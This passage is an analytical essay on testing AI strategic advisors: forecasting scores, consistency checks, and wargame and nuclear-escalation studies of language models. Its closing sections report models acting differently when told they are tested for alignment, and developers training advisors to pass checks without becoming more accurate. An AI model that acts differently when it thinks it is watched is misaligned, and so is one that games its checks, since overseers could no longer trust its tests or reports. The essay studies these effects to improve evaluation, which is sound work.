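In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing proven forecasters into separate panels and rewarding each person for coming close to the other panel's median. A forecaster who expects the other panel to research a question carefully has a reason to do the same, even if the question will never resolve.

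Many questions behind a recommendation never resolve, and they are easy to ask badly. Governments reinforce borders when they fear an attack, so an attack may be more likely when a government reinforces its border, even if reinforcement deters attacks. Karger and colleagues avoid this confusion by telling forecasters to assume that the government acts immediately and everything else stays as it is.

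Their first study randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. Everyone forecast ten quantities for 30 June 2021, such as covid cases, oil prices and the weather. One group could win $100 for the most accurate forecasts, another for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters, and a control group through a lottery. The table gives the median error in each group, where zero is the control group's average and lower is better.

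| Group | Error of the central forecast | Error over the whole range given |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scoring by outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On central forecasts, reciprocal scoring worked as well as scoring by outcomes (p = 0.40). It did slightly worse when the measure included people's low and high estimates (p = 0.03). This shows that the promise of a reciprocal score can make people forecast more accurately. It does not show whether the forecasters with the best reciprocal scores are the most accurate, which is what a ministry choosing an advisor needs to know. A cash prize also won't improve an AI system's forecasts unless its developer trains it on the score.

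For the second study, in August 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of a dozen proven forecasters to estimate how many Americans would die of covid under each of 13 policies. The teams could not communicate with each other, but their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Both the agreement and the speed would appeal to a government in a crisis.

However, isolated teams can agree closely and still both be badly wrong about their situation. The two teams' combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021 if policy did not change. The actual totals were just under 379,000 for 2020 and just under 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021. Later research supported parts of their policy ranking, such as the low value of banning only large gatherings. It found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had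 rated the best single policy, though they were judging a stricter order than most American states imposed.

The forecasters mostly seem to have answered honestly. Of the 19 who completed an anonymous survey, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven had sometimes reported something else, typically about 15% away from their real belief.

### Probabilities that must fit together

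A consistency check looks for answers that can't all be right, such as a 60% chance that a treaty survives and a 60% chance that it doesn't. It doesn't require a crowd of forecasters.

Suppose an advisor puts the chance of war at 12% by the end of 2027 and 8% by the end of 2030. Any war that starts by 2027 has also started by 2030, so the second figure can't be lower than the first. Replacing both with their average, 10%, improves the total squared error whatever happens:

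| What happens | Error with 12% and 8% | Error with 10% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No war by 2030 | 0.0208 | 0.0200 |
| War by 2027 | 1.6208 | 1.6200 |
| War between 2028 and 2030 | 0.8608 | 0.8200 |

The ministry therefore knows today that the advisor's two forecasts are at least 0.0008 worse than they needed to be. It doesn't know which forecast is wrong, and the guaranteed loss is tiny. If the true chance were 40% for both dates, an advisor that forecast 10% for both would pass the check despite a far larger error.

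*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tried checks of this kind on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 versions. The table shows how often the models failed badly, meaning that their inconsistency scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
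| Rewording a question leaves the answer unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Totals and records move in only one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Bayes' rule requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A). GPT-4 was much more consistent than its predecessor on every check except this one, the most complicated of the four. Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the bad failures on reworded questions. A ministry could also run the rewording check on recommendations by describing one simulated crisis in several ways.

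Inconsistency doesn't prove that a system is weak overall. Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. In rare cases, its evaluation of a position changed greatly when they rotated or mirrored the board in a way that made no difference to play. They also warn that a model can pass the consistency checks and still be wrong.

### Do consistent models forecast better?

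Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) compared forecasters' consistency with their later accuracy in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They built forecasters on eight language models and asked them groups of related questions to run ten kinds of consistency check. They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster's probabilities.

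For an event and its opposite, with stated probabilities f and g, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g))

If an advisor gives war a 50% chance and peace a 60% chance, the profit is 0.01, the threshold Paleka and colleagues set for a failure. If it gives war 5% and peace 85%, the total is again ten points away from 100%, but the profit is 0.03. That is how much the combined log score would improve, whether or not war came, if the answers were 8.8% and 91.2% instead. The measure penalizes the same gap more heavily near 0% and 100%, where the warnings that matter most to a ministry often lie.

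The next table shows the correlation between violations and Brier scores. A positive number means more consistent forecasters were more accurate. MMLU, in the last row, is a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects that developers use as a general test of language models.

| Measure | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
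| P(A) can't exceed P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Wrong answers on MMLU | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The first check is the most promising. For example, it tests whether an advisor that gives a 20% chance that a rival mobilises, and a 30% chance that the rival attacks if it mobilises, also gives a 6% chance that the rival does both. Recommendations depend on conditional forecasts like the 30%, so the check would be worth running even if it did not predict accuracy. The 0.92 is probably too high, because it is the highest of ten results, but the check also did well on the news questions.

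The combined score is much less impressive when compared with MMLU, an ordinary exam. Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, and Paleka and colleagues accept that this explains part of the correlation. The sample of eight models is also very small. Even with 16 independent forecasters, a correlation of 0.62 would have a 95% interval from about 0.18 to 0.85, so these results can't establish whether ten consistency checks are a better guide than MMLU. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and today's leading systems may make too few simple consistency errors for the checks to tell them apart, although one reasoning model of the time, OpenAI's o1-mini, still failed the check on opposites more than half the time.

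Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve in 2028. A ministry can score an advisor on them now and find out in 2028 whether consistency predicted accuracy.

### Aptitude tests and general benchmarks

*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in people's forecasting accuracy (a correlation of 0.87). The test combines reasoning tasks with selected questions about real events. Sensitivity to base rates and skill at updating on new evidence predicted accuracy even after controlling for general intelligence. The questions about real events ask for ranges as well as central estimates. In the sample item in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, each person gives five increasing values for an uncertain quantity, which together show how likely the person thinks different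 results are.

People who scored in the top 20% on the test were about as accurate at forecasting as known superforecasters. But only two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so a ministry that hired only from the top quarter would have rejected a third of them. Part of the test also takes time, because questions about real events can't be scored against outcomes until they resolve.

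The 75% figure is for people, and there are good reasons to expect a lower one for AI systems. An AI advisor may have seen many similar puzzles in training, so a high mark could reflect familiarity with them. Leading models may also all get nearly full marks. Suppose AI advisors' marks vary only a quarter as much as people's, and the relationship between marks and accuracy is otherwise the same. The variance in accuracy that the test explains would shrink to a sixteenth while the unexplained variance stayed the same, so the test would explain about 16% of the total variance instead of 75%.

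General benchmarks have the same weakness. In the 2024 comparison, MMLU scores explained about 30% of the variation in accuracy on questions from forecasting sites and 14% on questions written from news. These benchmarks also test the model without the software around it, so both of FutureSearch's forecasters would have received the same score, although one was more accurate. They would also not measure how recent the model's information is, which directly affects its forecasts.

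### When the crowd is wrong

The main objection to intersubjective scores is that they can't identify an advisor that is right when everyone else is wrong. Suppose the crowd gives an invasion a 10% chance, and the true probability is 60%. An advisor that says 60% gets a proxy score of 0.25, while one that says 12% gets 0.0004. Lower scores are better, so the ministry's records will show the second advisor far ahead until an invasion happens. If it does happen, their Brier scores will be 0.16 and 0.77.

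An advisor that copies the market price scores no better than the consensus baseline, but it gets a perfect proxy score if the proxy is that same price.

The crowd doesn't have to be badly wrong for the ranking to fail. Write e for the advisor's error, q − p, and b for the crowd's, c − p. The average proxy score is then

average of e² + average of b² − 2 × average of (e × b)

The last term lowers the score of an advisor whose errors resemble the crowd's. In the next example, the crowd is typically off by eight percentage points, and errors average out to zero.

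| | Advisor unlike the crowd | Advisor like the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error | 10 points | 12 points |
| Correlation with the crowd's errors | 0 | 0.8 |
| Penalty in the expected Brier score | 0.0100 | 0.0144 |
| Proxy score | 0.0164 | 0.0054 |

The worse forecaster wins easily, and would win with any correlation above about 0.23. Asking more questions would only make the ministry more confident in the wrong answer.

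If the crowd consists of AI systems, their errors are likely to be highly correlated, because developers train them on much of the same text. If ten advisors had independent errors of 12 points each, their average forecast would be off by only 3.8 points. If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, the average would be off by 9.6 points, and adding more similar advisors could not reduce that below 9.3.

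Pushing the average away from 50% can then make it less accurate. Witkowski and colleagues explain the adjustment with a coin that lands on one side 80% of the time, though nobody knows which side. Two people each flip it once in private, both see heads, and both forecast a 68% chance of heads next time. Together they have seen two heads, so the best combined forecast is about 76%. But if both watched the same flip, the best combined forecast is still 68%. Two AI advisors that have read the same Reuters story are like the people who watched the same flip, even if different companies built them.

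Shared errors are hard to measure, because luck makes everyone look alike. If two perfect advisors give an event its true 20% chance and it happens, both are 80 points off. A high correlation between advisors' misses therefore doesn't show that they share any mistakes. A ministry can calculate how much the crowd's errors have distorted a comparison between advisors A and B. If o is the outcome, 1 or 0, then on any set of resolved questions

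Brier difference = proxy difference + 2 × average of (q_A − q_B)(c − o)

The last term is the correction. Because it contains all the random variation in the outcomes, measuring it takes about as many resolved questions as comparing the two advisors directly. The ministry could measure it on questions that resolve within months and assume it is the same for questions that take decades, but a crowd that is unbiased about next quarter's oil price may still be badly biased about a war in 2040.

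### What defenders can reply

Defenders of intersubjective scoring can point out that most advisors who disagree with a good crowd are wrong. The Good Judgment data support this, since the proxy score picked the better forecaster nearly three times in four. For a question that resolves in 2040, or never, the practical alternative to intersubjective scoring may be to trust whichever advisor sounds most convincing.

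To address the worry about bias, Karger and colleagues choose panel members with strong records, so that nobody gains by expecting the others to be biased. For private information, they suggest large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A large team doesn't help with an intercepted phone call that only a few cleared officials have seen. An advisor that has read the intercept will score badly against a panel that hasn't, so the ministry should give both the same documents.

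A ministry can also ask an advisor for both its own forecast and its prediction of what others will say. *Metapredictions as Tools for Identifying Talented Forecasters* (Helmer, 2024) used a similar design. People made their own forecast, predicted the answers of an average forecaster and of superforecasters, and could then revise. An advisor that says 40% and correctly predicts that others will say 10% has at least shown that it understands the consensus it is rejecting. The ministry can then ask why it disagrees.

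Scoring the advisor against the panel's later forecasts may also help. If the panel moves from 10% in January to 30% in June, an advisor that said 40% in January looks better against the June figure than one that said 10%. The panel will have learned something by June, but it may still hold any mistakes that the news hasn't exposed. The ministry shouldn't let the panel see the advisor's forecasts in the meantime, because the panel might move towards them.

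These measures make the scores useful for rejecting poor advisors and finding disagreements worth investigating. They don't justify rejecting an advisor with a good live record just because it disagrees with the panel.

### Training on the proxy

The correlations in these studies come from forecasters whose developers were not training them on the proxy. These correlations may not hold once a company learns which score wins the contract. If the true probability is p and the crowd's estimate is biased by b, the answer with the best expected proxy score is p + b, so training on the proxy teaches the advisor to reproduce the crowd's mistake.

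Mixing in real outcomes reduces this problem. Suppose a developer gives a weight of w to agreement with the crowd and 1 − w to accuracy on the outcome, both measured by squared error. The best answer is then

(1 − w)p + wc

If the crowd's forecast gets 75% of the weight in the score and the outcome gets the rest, an advisor that estimates a risk at 40% but expects the crowd to say 10% will learn to report 17.5%. The ministry would lose most of the advisor's warning that the risk is higher than the crowd thinks.

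If advisors train only to match one another, even a crowd forecast gives no protection, because any answer they all share gets a perfect score. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three people who forecast pandemic deaths over the next century and win a prize only if they agree. They can win by all doing the research and saying 500 million, or by all saying zero without doing any. In the paper's model, the lazy answer stops working if everyone knows that at least one person will always do the research and expects careful research to lead to the same answer. A panel of AI advisors would need a similar safeguard, such as human forecasters or a steady supply of resolved questions.

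Training for consistency can go wrong too. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question before answering, its rate of serious failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on opposites but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on reworded questions. Paleka and colleagues automatically adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent. The model improved on the checks used for the adjustment, but showed no reliable gain on other checks or in accuracy. An advisor can also pass several consistency checks by answering 50% to every question.

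Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary invent new checks that the forecaster is likely to fail. A ministry could write such checks about its own region and keep them from the developer. It should also compare each new version's proxy scores with that version's live record. If consistency keeps improving while the Brier score on resolved questions doesn't, the developer has probably trained the advisor to pass the checks.

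## Wargames and simulated crises as tests

A wargame is a simulated crisis or war in which players make decisions and rules or umpires decide the results. It can test an advisor on a naval blockade now, when a real one might not happen for decades. It also tests the advisor's recommendations, which most forecasting questions don't. But the game's designers shape its results, so a good performance is evidence of good advice only to the extent that the game is realistic.

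### How a game becomes a test

*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, software that can run a whole game without people. The evaluator writes a scenario, such as a dispute between two invented Central Asian countries over a province. A language model plays each country's leader and writes a plan in prose without seeing the other side's. A model also acts as umpire, with instructions to combine the two plans into a story of what happens next and to "include unexpected consequences". Because the models' answers vary at random, the evaluator runs the same game many times and counts how often a given outcome occurs.

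Hogan and Brennen counted armed conflicts. Fighting broke out in one of 20 runs when both leaders had instructions to avoid war at all costs, in four when only one did, and in 14 when both were willing to start or accept a war. The difference between one and 14 is far too large to be luck, but a gap as large as that between one and four would appear by chance about a third of the time. Other evaluators count wins, steps up an escalation ladder, or how often an advisor matches human experts or changes its answer.

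Small differences in win rate take many games to detect. Suppose a ministry wants to know whether its new advisor beats the old one in 55% of games or only 50%. Each game is a win or a loss, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the earlier sample-size formula gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5² / 0.05² ≈ 780

AI systems could play 780 games against each other within 13 hours at the speed of Snow Globe, which took less than a minute to run an exercise that takes a small group of people twenty minutes or more. If senior officials needed two days for each game, the same 780 games would take them more than four years without a day off. With 50 games, the ministry could reliably detect only a win rate of about 70% or higher.

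### Do AI players choose what people would choose?

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, who formed 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan, where small Chinese militia vessels confronted an American carrier group. In the first move, the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they planned a response after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The models simulated discussions among similar teams, in 80 games for each set-up.

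GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on ten actions and GPT-4o on nine. A match means only that the difference wasn't statistically significant. If about half the teams choose an action, a comparison of 48 teams with 80 simulated games can reliably detect only gaps of roughly 26 percentage points or more, so a model and the experts could still differ widely on some matched actions. The count of matches also treats every action as equally important. GPT-3.5 had the most matches, but it was more likely than the two later models to fire at the Chinese vessels.

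*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, against groups of students at US universities. Each group played a country or organisation in one of four crises, such as a dispute over Greenland. In each round, the group chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. The models received the same briefings and menus. They made the same choice as the students in 25% to 54% of cases in the first round, but only 16% to 33% in the second. Picking at random from such menus would match the students 17% to 33% of the time, so by the second round the models did little or no better than chance.

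It is hard to say whether that reflects badly on the models. The study had roughly one student group for each role, so it can't show how often two student groups would have agreed. Scoring advisors on how closely they match experts also has the same weakness as scoring forecasts against a crowd, because it penalizes an advisor that is right when the experts are wrong.

### Escalation scores

Much of the alarm about AI advisors comes from studies of how readily they escalate. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, five models each played eight countries through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five were prone to sudden escalation. For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues from the Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI asked seven models for advice in 400 scenarios.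 They swapped different countries into each scenario to make 66,473 questions. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models often recommended less force to Russia and China than to the United States and Britain.

Elbaum and Panter (2025) replied in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that users can control much of this behaviour themselves. They reran the neutral version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. In some runs they lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, and in others they added an instruction of fewer than 50 words.

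| Set-up | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, original instructions | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Told to weigh its objectives against the risk of unintended responses | 4.61 | −28% |
| Told to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of these models in national security are premature. Ten runs per set-up with one small model are not enough on their own to support that conclusion. But the experiment shows that a ministry should test the advisor with the same settings and instructions it will use in practice. It also weakens the original studies, because one added instruction cut the score by more than half, which suggests the score reflects the instructions as much as the model.

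A low escalation score isn't proof of good advice either. The game doesn't measure whether the countries achieved their other objectives, as Elbaum and Panter acknowledge, so an advisor that surrendered in every crisis would score extremely well. A government needs an advisor that can tell whether a show of force would deter an attack or provoke one.

The largest study of newer models is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), again from CSIS and Scale AI, the company developing the Thunderforge planning system. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, gave about 380,000 answers to questions based on 151 scenarios. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, and the share of answers that chose either a threat or use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to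 23% for GLM.

The share depended heavily on which country the model was advising, averaging 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some of the differences may be appropriate. They read a small sample of answers closely, and a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the share significantly for three of the eight models, by four to eight percentage points.

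### Different answers to the same crisis

Consistency is easier to score than quality because it doesn't require a right answer. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, used a version of the Taiwan game but let five models write their advice freely. They collected 20 answers to the same prompt and compared every pair with a program that estimates how similar two texts are in meaning:

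Inconsistency = average over all pairs of (1 − similarity)

On the inconsistency scale that Shrivastava and colleagues used, identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones about 1. To calibrate it, they altered ordinary answers. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37. They treated 0.25 or more as a sign of a real difference in meaning, and all five models exceeded it. For most of the models, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could cause more inconsistency than the randomness in how the models choose words.

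Newer models still change their advice when asked the same question again. Jensen and colleagues asked every question in the nuclear benchmark five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of these questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once would not see this variation. If an advisor recommends nuclear use in 2% of runs, that advice has a 90% chance of not appearing in five runs, and it takes about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

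Some of the disagreement may come from the multiple-choice format. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19% of answers about crises and 14 of 24 answers about arms control. In those answers, they mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them. If a model would recommend negotiating while keeping forces on alert but has to pick one option, its choice might vary from day to day even though its recommendation hasn't changed.

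Consistent advice can still be bad. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on the crisis questions and chose to use nuclear weapons most often. In a contest that involves bluffing, an opponent can exploit an advisor that always makes the same move. A ministry would do better to require consistent estimates of the risks and let the recommendation vary when two courses of action are about equally good.

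### Games with a winner

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next action, announced what they would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Of the 21 games, 18 were between different models, and in the other three a model played a copy of itself. The table shows each model's wins and losses against the other models.

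| Model | No deadline | With a deadline | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

The overall ranking is weak evidence. A player with an even chance in each game would win at least eight out of 12 about 19% of the time. The reversals under deadlines are more striking. If deadlines made no difference, splits as uneven as Claude's and GPT-5.2's would each appear about 6% of the time. The two results aren't independent, though, because the models were playing each other. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of other features of those scenarios.

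With a deadline, GPT-5.2's behaviour changed as well as its results. On a scale where all-out nuclear war is 1,000, its most escalatory action in each game had a median score of 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. A ministry that had tested it only in crises without a deadline would have thought it unusually cautious. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

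Games like these also produce forecasts that resolve within a turn. Claude's predictions of its opponents' actions were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. But an advisor with a low average error can still be wrong when it matters most. In one game, Claude was close to total victory when it predicted that GPT-5.2 would stop at a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In two other games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of bluffing just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it.

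Crisis games are short, so they reveal little about whether an advisor can carry out a plan over hundreds of decisions. *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026) uses the computer game Civilization VI to test this. Its author, who builds AI systems for governments, had found his earlier test of 3,497 multiple-choice questions about British law and government too easy, because GPT-5 scored 99.26%. Civilization lasts hundreds of turns and offers six ways to win, so a player has to choose one and notice which ones its rivals are pursuing.

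In one game, an AI agent had a dominant trade network and allies on every border, but for about a hundred turns it failed to notice French culture spreading through every city. By then it had no peaceful way to stop the spread, so it built two nuclear devices and destroyed Toulouse on turn 305, but France still won. In another game, France spread Catholicism for 76 turns while the agent had tools to track religion and instructions to use them.

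The developer says the agent missed the threat because it learns only what it asks for. A person sees units moving on the map, but the agent has to request each piece of information through one of 76 software tools. A few games can't establish how often this happens, and better software might have displayed the threat automatically. The failure is still a useful warning for a government, which will rely on the model and its software together. An AI strategic advisor that searches intelligence databases could also miss a threat if it never runs the right search.

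### Do games predict real decisions?

None of these results shows that success in a game carries over to the real world. The best evidence that games can predict anything comes from experiments with people. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, asked 21 game theorists to forecast the parties' decisions in six real conflicts by choosing from a list of options. Some students forecast the same decisions using only their judgement. Others acted out the conflicts in assigned roles, and the decision they reached counted as their forecast.

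In the five conflicts where the parties interacted with each other, the game theorists were right 28% of the time and the students using judgement 27%, according to *Role Play Works*. Guessing from a list of four options would be right 25% of the time. *Assessing Game Theory* (2012), a commentary on the experiment, reports that role-play had half the error rate of unaided judgement and was more accurate than the other methods in five of the six conflicts.

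Green then added three conflicts of the kinds that game theorists prefer, in case the original selection had disadvantaged the game theorists. Across all eight conflicts, the game theorists were right 31% of the time, students using their own judgement 32% and role-players 62%. The role-players' advantage is large, but the sample is only eight conflicts, however many people forecast each one.

In a related study by Green and J. Scott Armstrong, experts were no more accurate when they felt more confident. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that they were right in 28% of the 68 forecasts they felt most sure of and 41% of the 35 they felt least sure of. This difference could easily be due to chance.

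Role-play plausibly works because people find it hard to work out in their heads how several parties will keep reacting to one another, and acting out the reactions makes this easier. The students had no special expertise, so their success is evidence for the method rather than for their skill as strategists. Similarly, a game between AI players might predict a crisis well even if none of them would make a good advisor.

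AI players may also be worse than students at playing a part. In the Taiwan game, simulated teams of pacifists and "aggressive sociopaths" didn't behave significantly differently. The hawks and doves in Snow Globe did behave differently, perhaps because their instructions gave them goals as well as temperaments. If a model plays every foreign leader much the same way, its games will mostly show what the model would do.

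A ministry can check whether simulated frequencies match real outcomes with the scores it already uses for forecasts. Suppose it simulates a fishing dispute 100 times and the rival backs down in 70 runs. It can record a 70% forecast and score it when the real dispute ends. Hogan and Brennen warn against putting much trust in the raw frequencies from their game. Scoring a few dozen small disputes would show whether such frequencies are calibrated, but not whether the method also works for a nuclear crisis.

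### The games that history remembers

In the 1960s, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff ran a series of games about Vietnam called Sigma. Senior officials took part in a 1964 game in which the American side bombed North Vietnam. The bombing failed to break the North's will, and the United States was drawn further into the war. The real bombing campaign began in 1965 and had much the same result.

In the summer of 1941, Japan's Total War Research Institute had promising young officials, military officers and company employees form a mock cabinet and work through a war with the United States. They concluded that Japan would run short of ships and materials and lose a long war, and that the Soviet Union would eventually join its enemies. They presented these conclusions to the real cabinet in August, but Japan still attacked Pearl Harbor in December.

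These cases show that a game can produce a correct and unwelcome answer while there is still time to act on it, but because of survivorship bias, they don't show how often games are right. Hardly anyone remembers a game that predicted a war that never came. To estimate a success rate, a historian would need the predictions from every game in a series, recorded before the events.

The Japanese result also depended heavily on estimates of oil, shipping and industrial output, so a good economist might have reached the same conclusion without a game. To show that the game improved the forecast, an evaluator would have to compare it with a forecast that used the same figures without role-play, as Green did by including people who relied on judgement alone.

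### Rules, umpires and opponents

A wargame's rules can produce a result that looks like a player's choice. In Payne's simulation, random accidents sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one, and at least one occurred in 86% of games. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times an accident had raised a less extreme choice to the maximum. Anyone who counted nuclear wars without checking the log would have mistaken those two for GPT-5.2's own choices.

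How a game is scored also affects behaviour. Every game in Payne's tournament had a winner, and a player could win with a devastating nuclear strike, which a real government might regard as a catastrophe for both sides. The rules may also help explain why no model conceded anything, since a concession brought a player closer to defeat and the scoring didn't allow both sides to do well. A ministry could test that explanation by replaying the same scenarios with different scoring.

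When a game has no fixed rules, the umpire decides what works based on their own beliefs. An umpire who thinks bombing makes enemies give up will reward the player who bombs. Hogan and Brennen found that an AI umpire sometimes invented plans that the players hadn't made. When one model plays both sides and judges the result, the same mistaken idea of how governments behave may affect both the moves and the judgment. Giving the same moves to several umpires, including people with opposing views, would show how much the result depends on who is judging.

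A win rate also depends on the opponents. In Payne's tournament, Claude won five of its six games against Gemini and split its six games with GPT-5.2. At those rates, it would have won 75% of its games if three quarters of them had been against Gemini, and 58% if three quarters had been against GPT-5.2. A real rival may not resemble either model. The advisor should therefore face people, older models and systems built to exploit its habits, and the ministry should look at the results against each opponent separately before averaging them.

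Scenarios based on history have the same leakage problem as backtests, because models have been trained on accounts of how the Cuban missile crisis ended. Jensen and colleagues withheld most of their 2025 questions to keep them out of training data. They released the scenarios and responses from the 2026 benchmark so that others could check the work, but later models may be trained on them. Using invented countries avoids some of this leakage, but it also removes the real doctrines and histories that an advisor should take into account. A ministry can write new scenarios about real countries and keep them secret.

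Defenders of wargames can accept most of these criticisms and still make a good case for using them. All the advisors in a test face the same rules, so the comparison may be fair even if the game isn't realistic. Failures are also more informative than successes. If an advisor ignores a threat for a hundred turns, or recommends opposite actions in the same crisis, a ministry learns about the problem before the advisor handles a real crisis. The ministry can also restart a game from the same position to measure what a piece of advice changed. These are strong arguments for using games to reject or repair advisors, but much weaker arguments for trusting whichever advisor wins.

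### When the advisor can tell it is a test

A test is useful only if the advisor behaves the same way outside it. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Five features of the scenario could each be high or low: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times, then did so again with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start.

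Adding the sentence lowered average willingness to start a war from 20.7 to 7.3, and willingness fell for all 20 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rating fell from 26.8 to almost zero. The sentence also changed which factor affected the ratings most. The chance of success had the largest effect for 17 models without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 models with it.

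After adjusting for the smaller spread of the ratings, Chupilkin found no clear change in how much civilian deaths affected the models' ratings, while domestic support and the chance of success mattered less. A ministry that looked only at the average rating would have concluded that its advisor had become more peaceful, and missed that the advice now depended less on whether the war could be won.

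Chupilkin doesn't claim that the models were deceiving anyone. The added sentence both discloses the test and hints at the kind of answer the tester wants, and the experiment can't separate these two effects. An ordinary wargame wouldn't include such an explicit notice, but a model might still recognise it as a test from the invented countries or the numbered list of options. In that case, the version without the sentence was probably not a natural setting either.

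A ministry can run the same crisis with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the answers. It can also vary one fact at a time, as Chupilkin did, and check whether the advice changes sensibly, for example whether the advisor becomes less willing to fight as the odds get worse. The most realistic version would put simulated crises into the advisor's normal work, with the same format and databases as real requests. This is hard for a major war, because a convincing fake would need thousands of consistent reports, and the officials handling them would have to know that none of it was real.

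## Judging advice that was acted on

A government that follows a recommendation can see the result, but nobody can see what the best alternative would have produced. The value of the advice is the difference between the two. If a state reinforces its border and stays at peace, the advice may have prevented a war, or it may have cost money and changed nothing. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, called these missing comparisons the "elusive control groups" in policy debates.

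### The option nobody tried

Suppose an advisor gives a 5% chance of war if the state reinforces a disputed border and 20% if it concedes the territory. The state reinforces and there is no war, so the 5% forecast gets an excellent Brier score of 0.0025. The 20% forecast never resolves. The advisor would have got the same score if it had said 60% or 99% instead of 20%, although the case for reinforcing depended on that forecast. If the advisor's real estimate of the chance of war after conceding was 2%, the state may have kept troops on the border unnecessarily.

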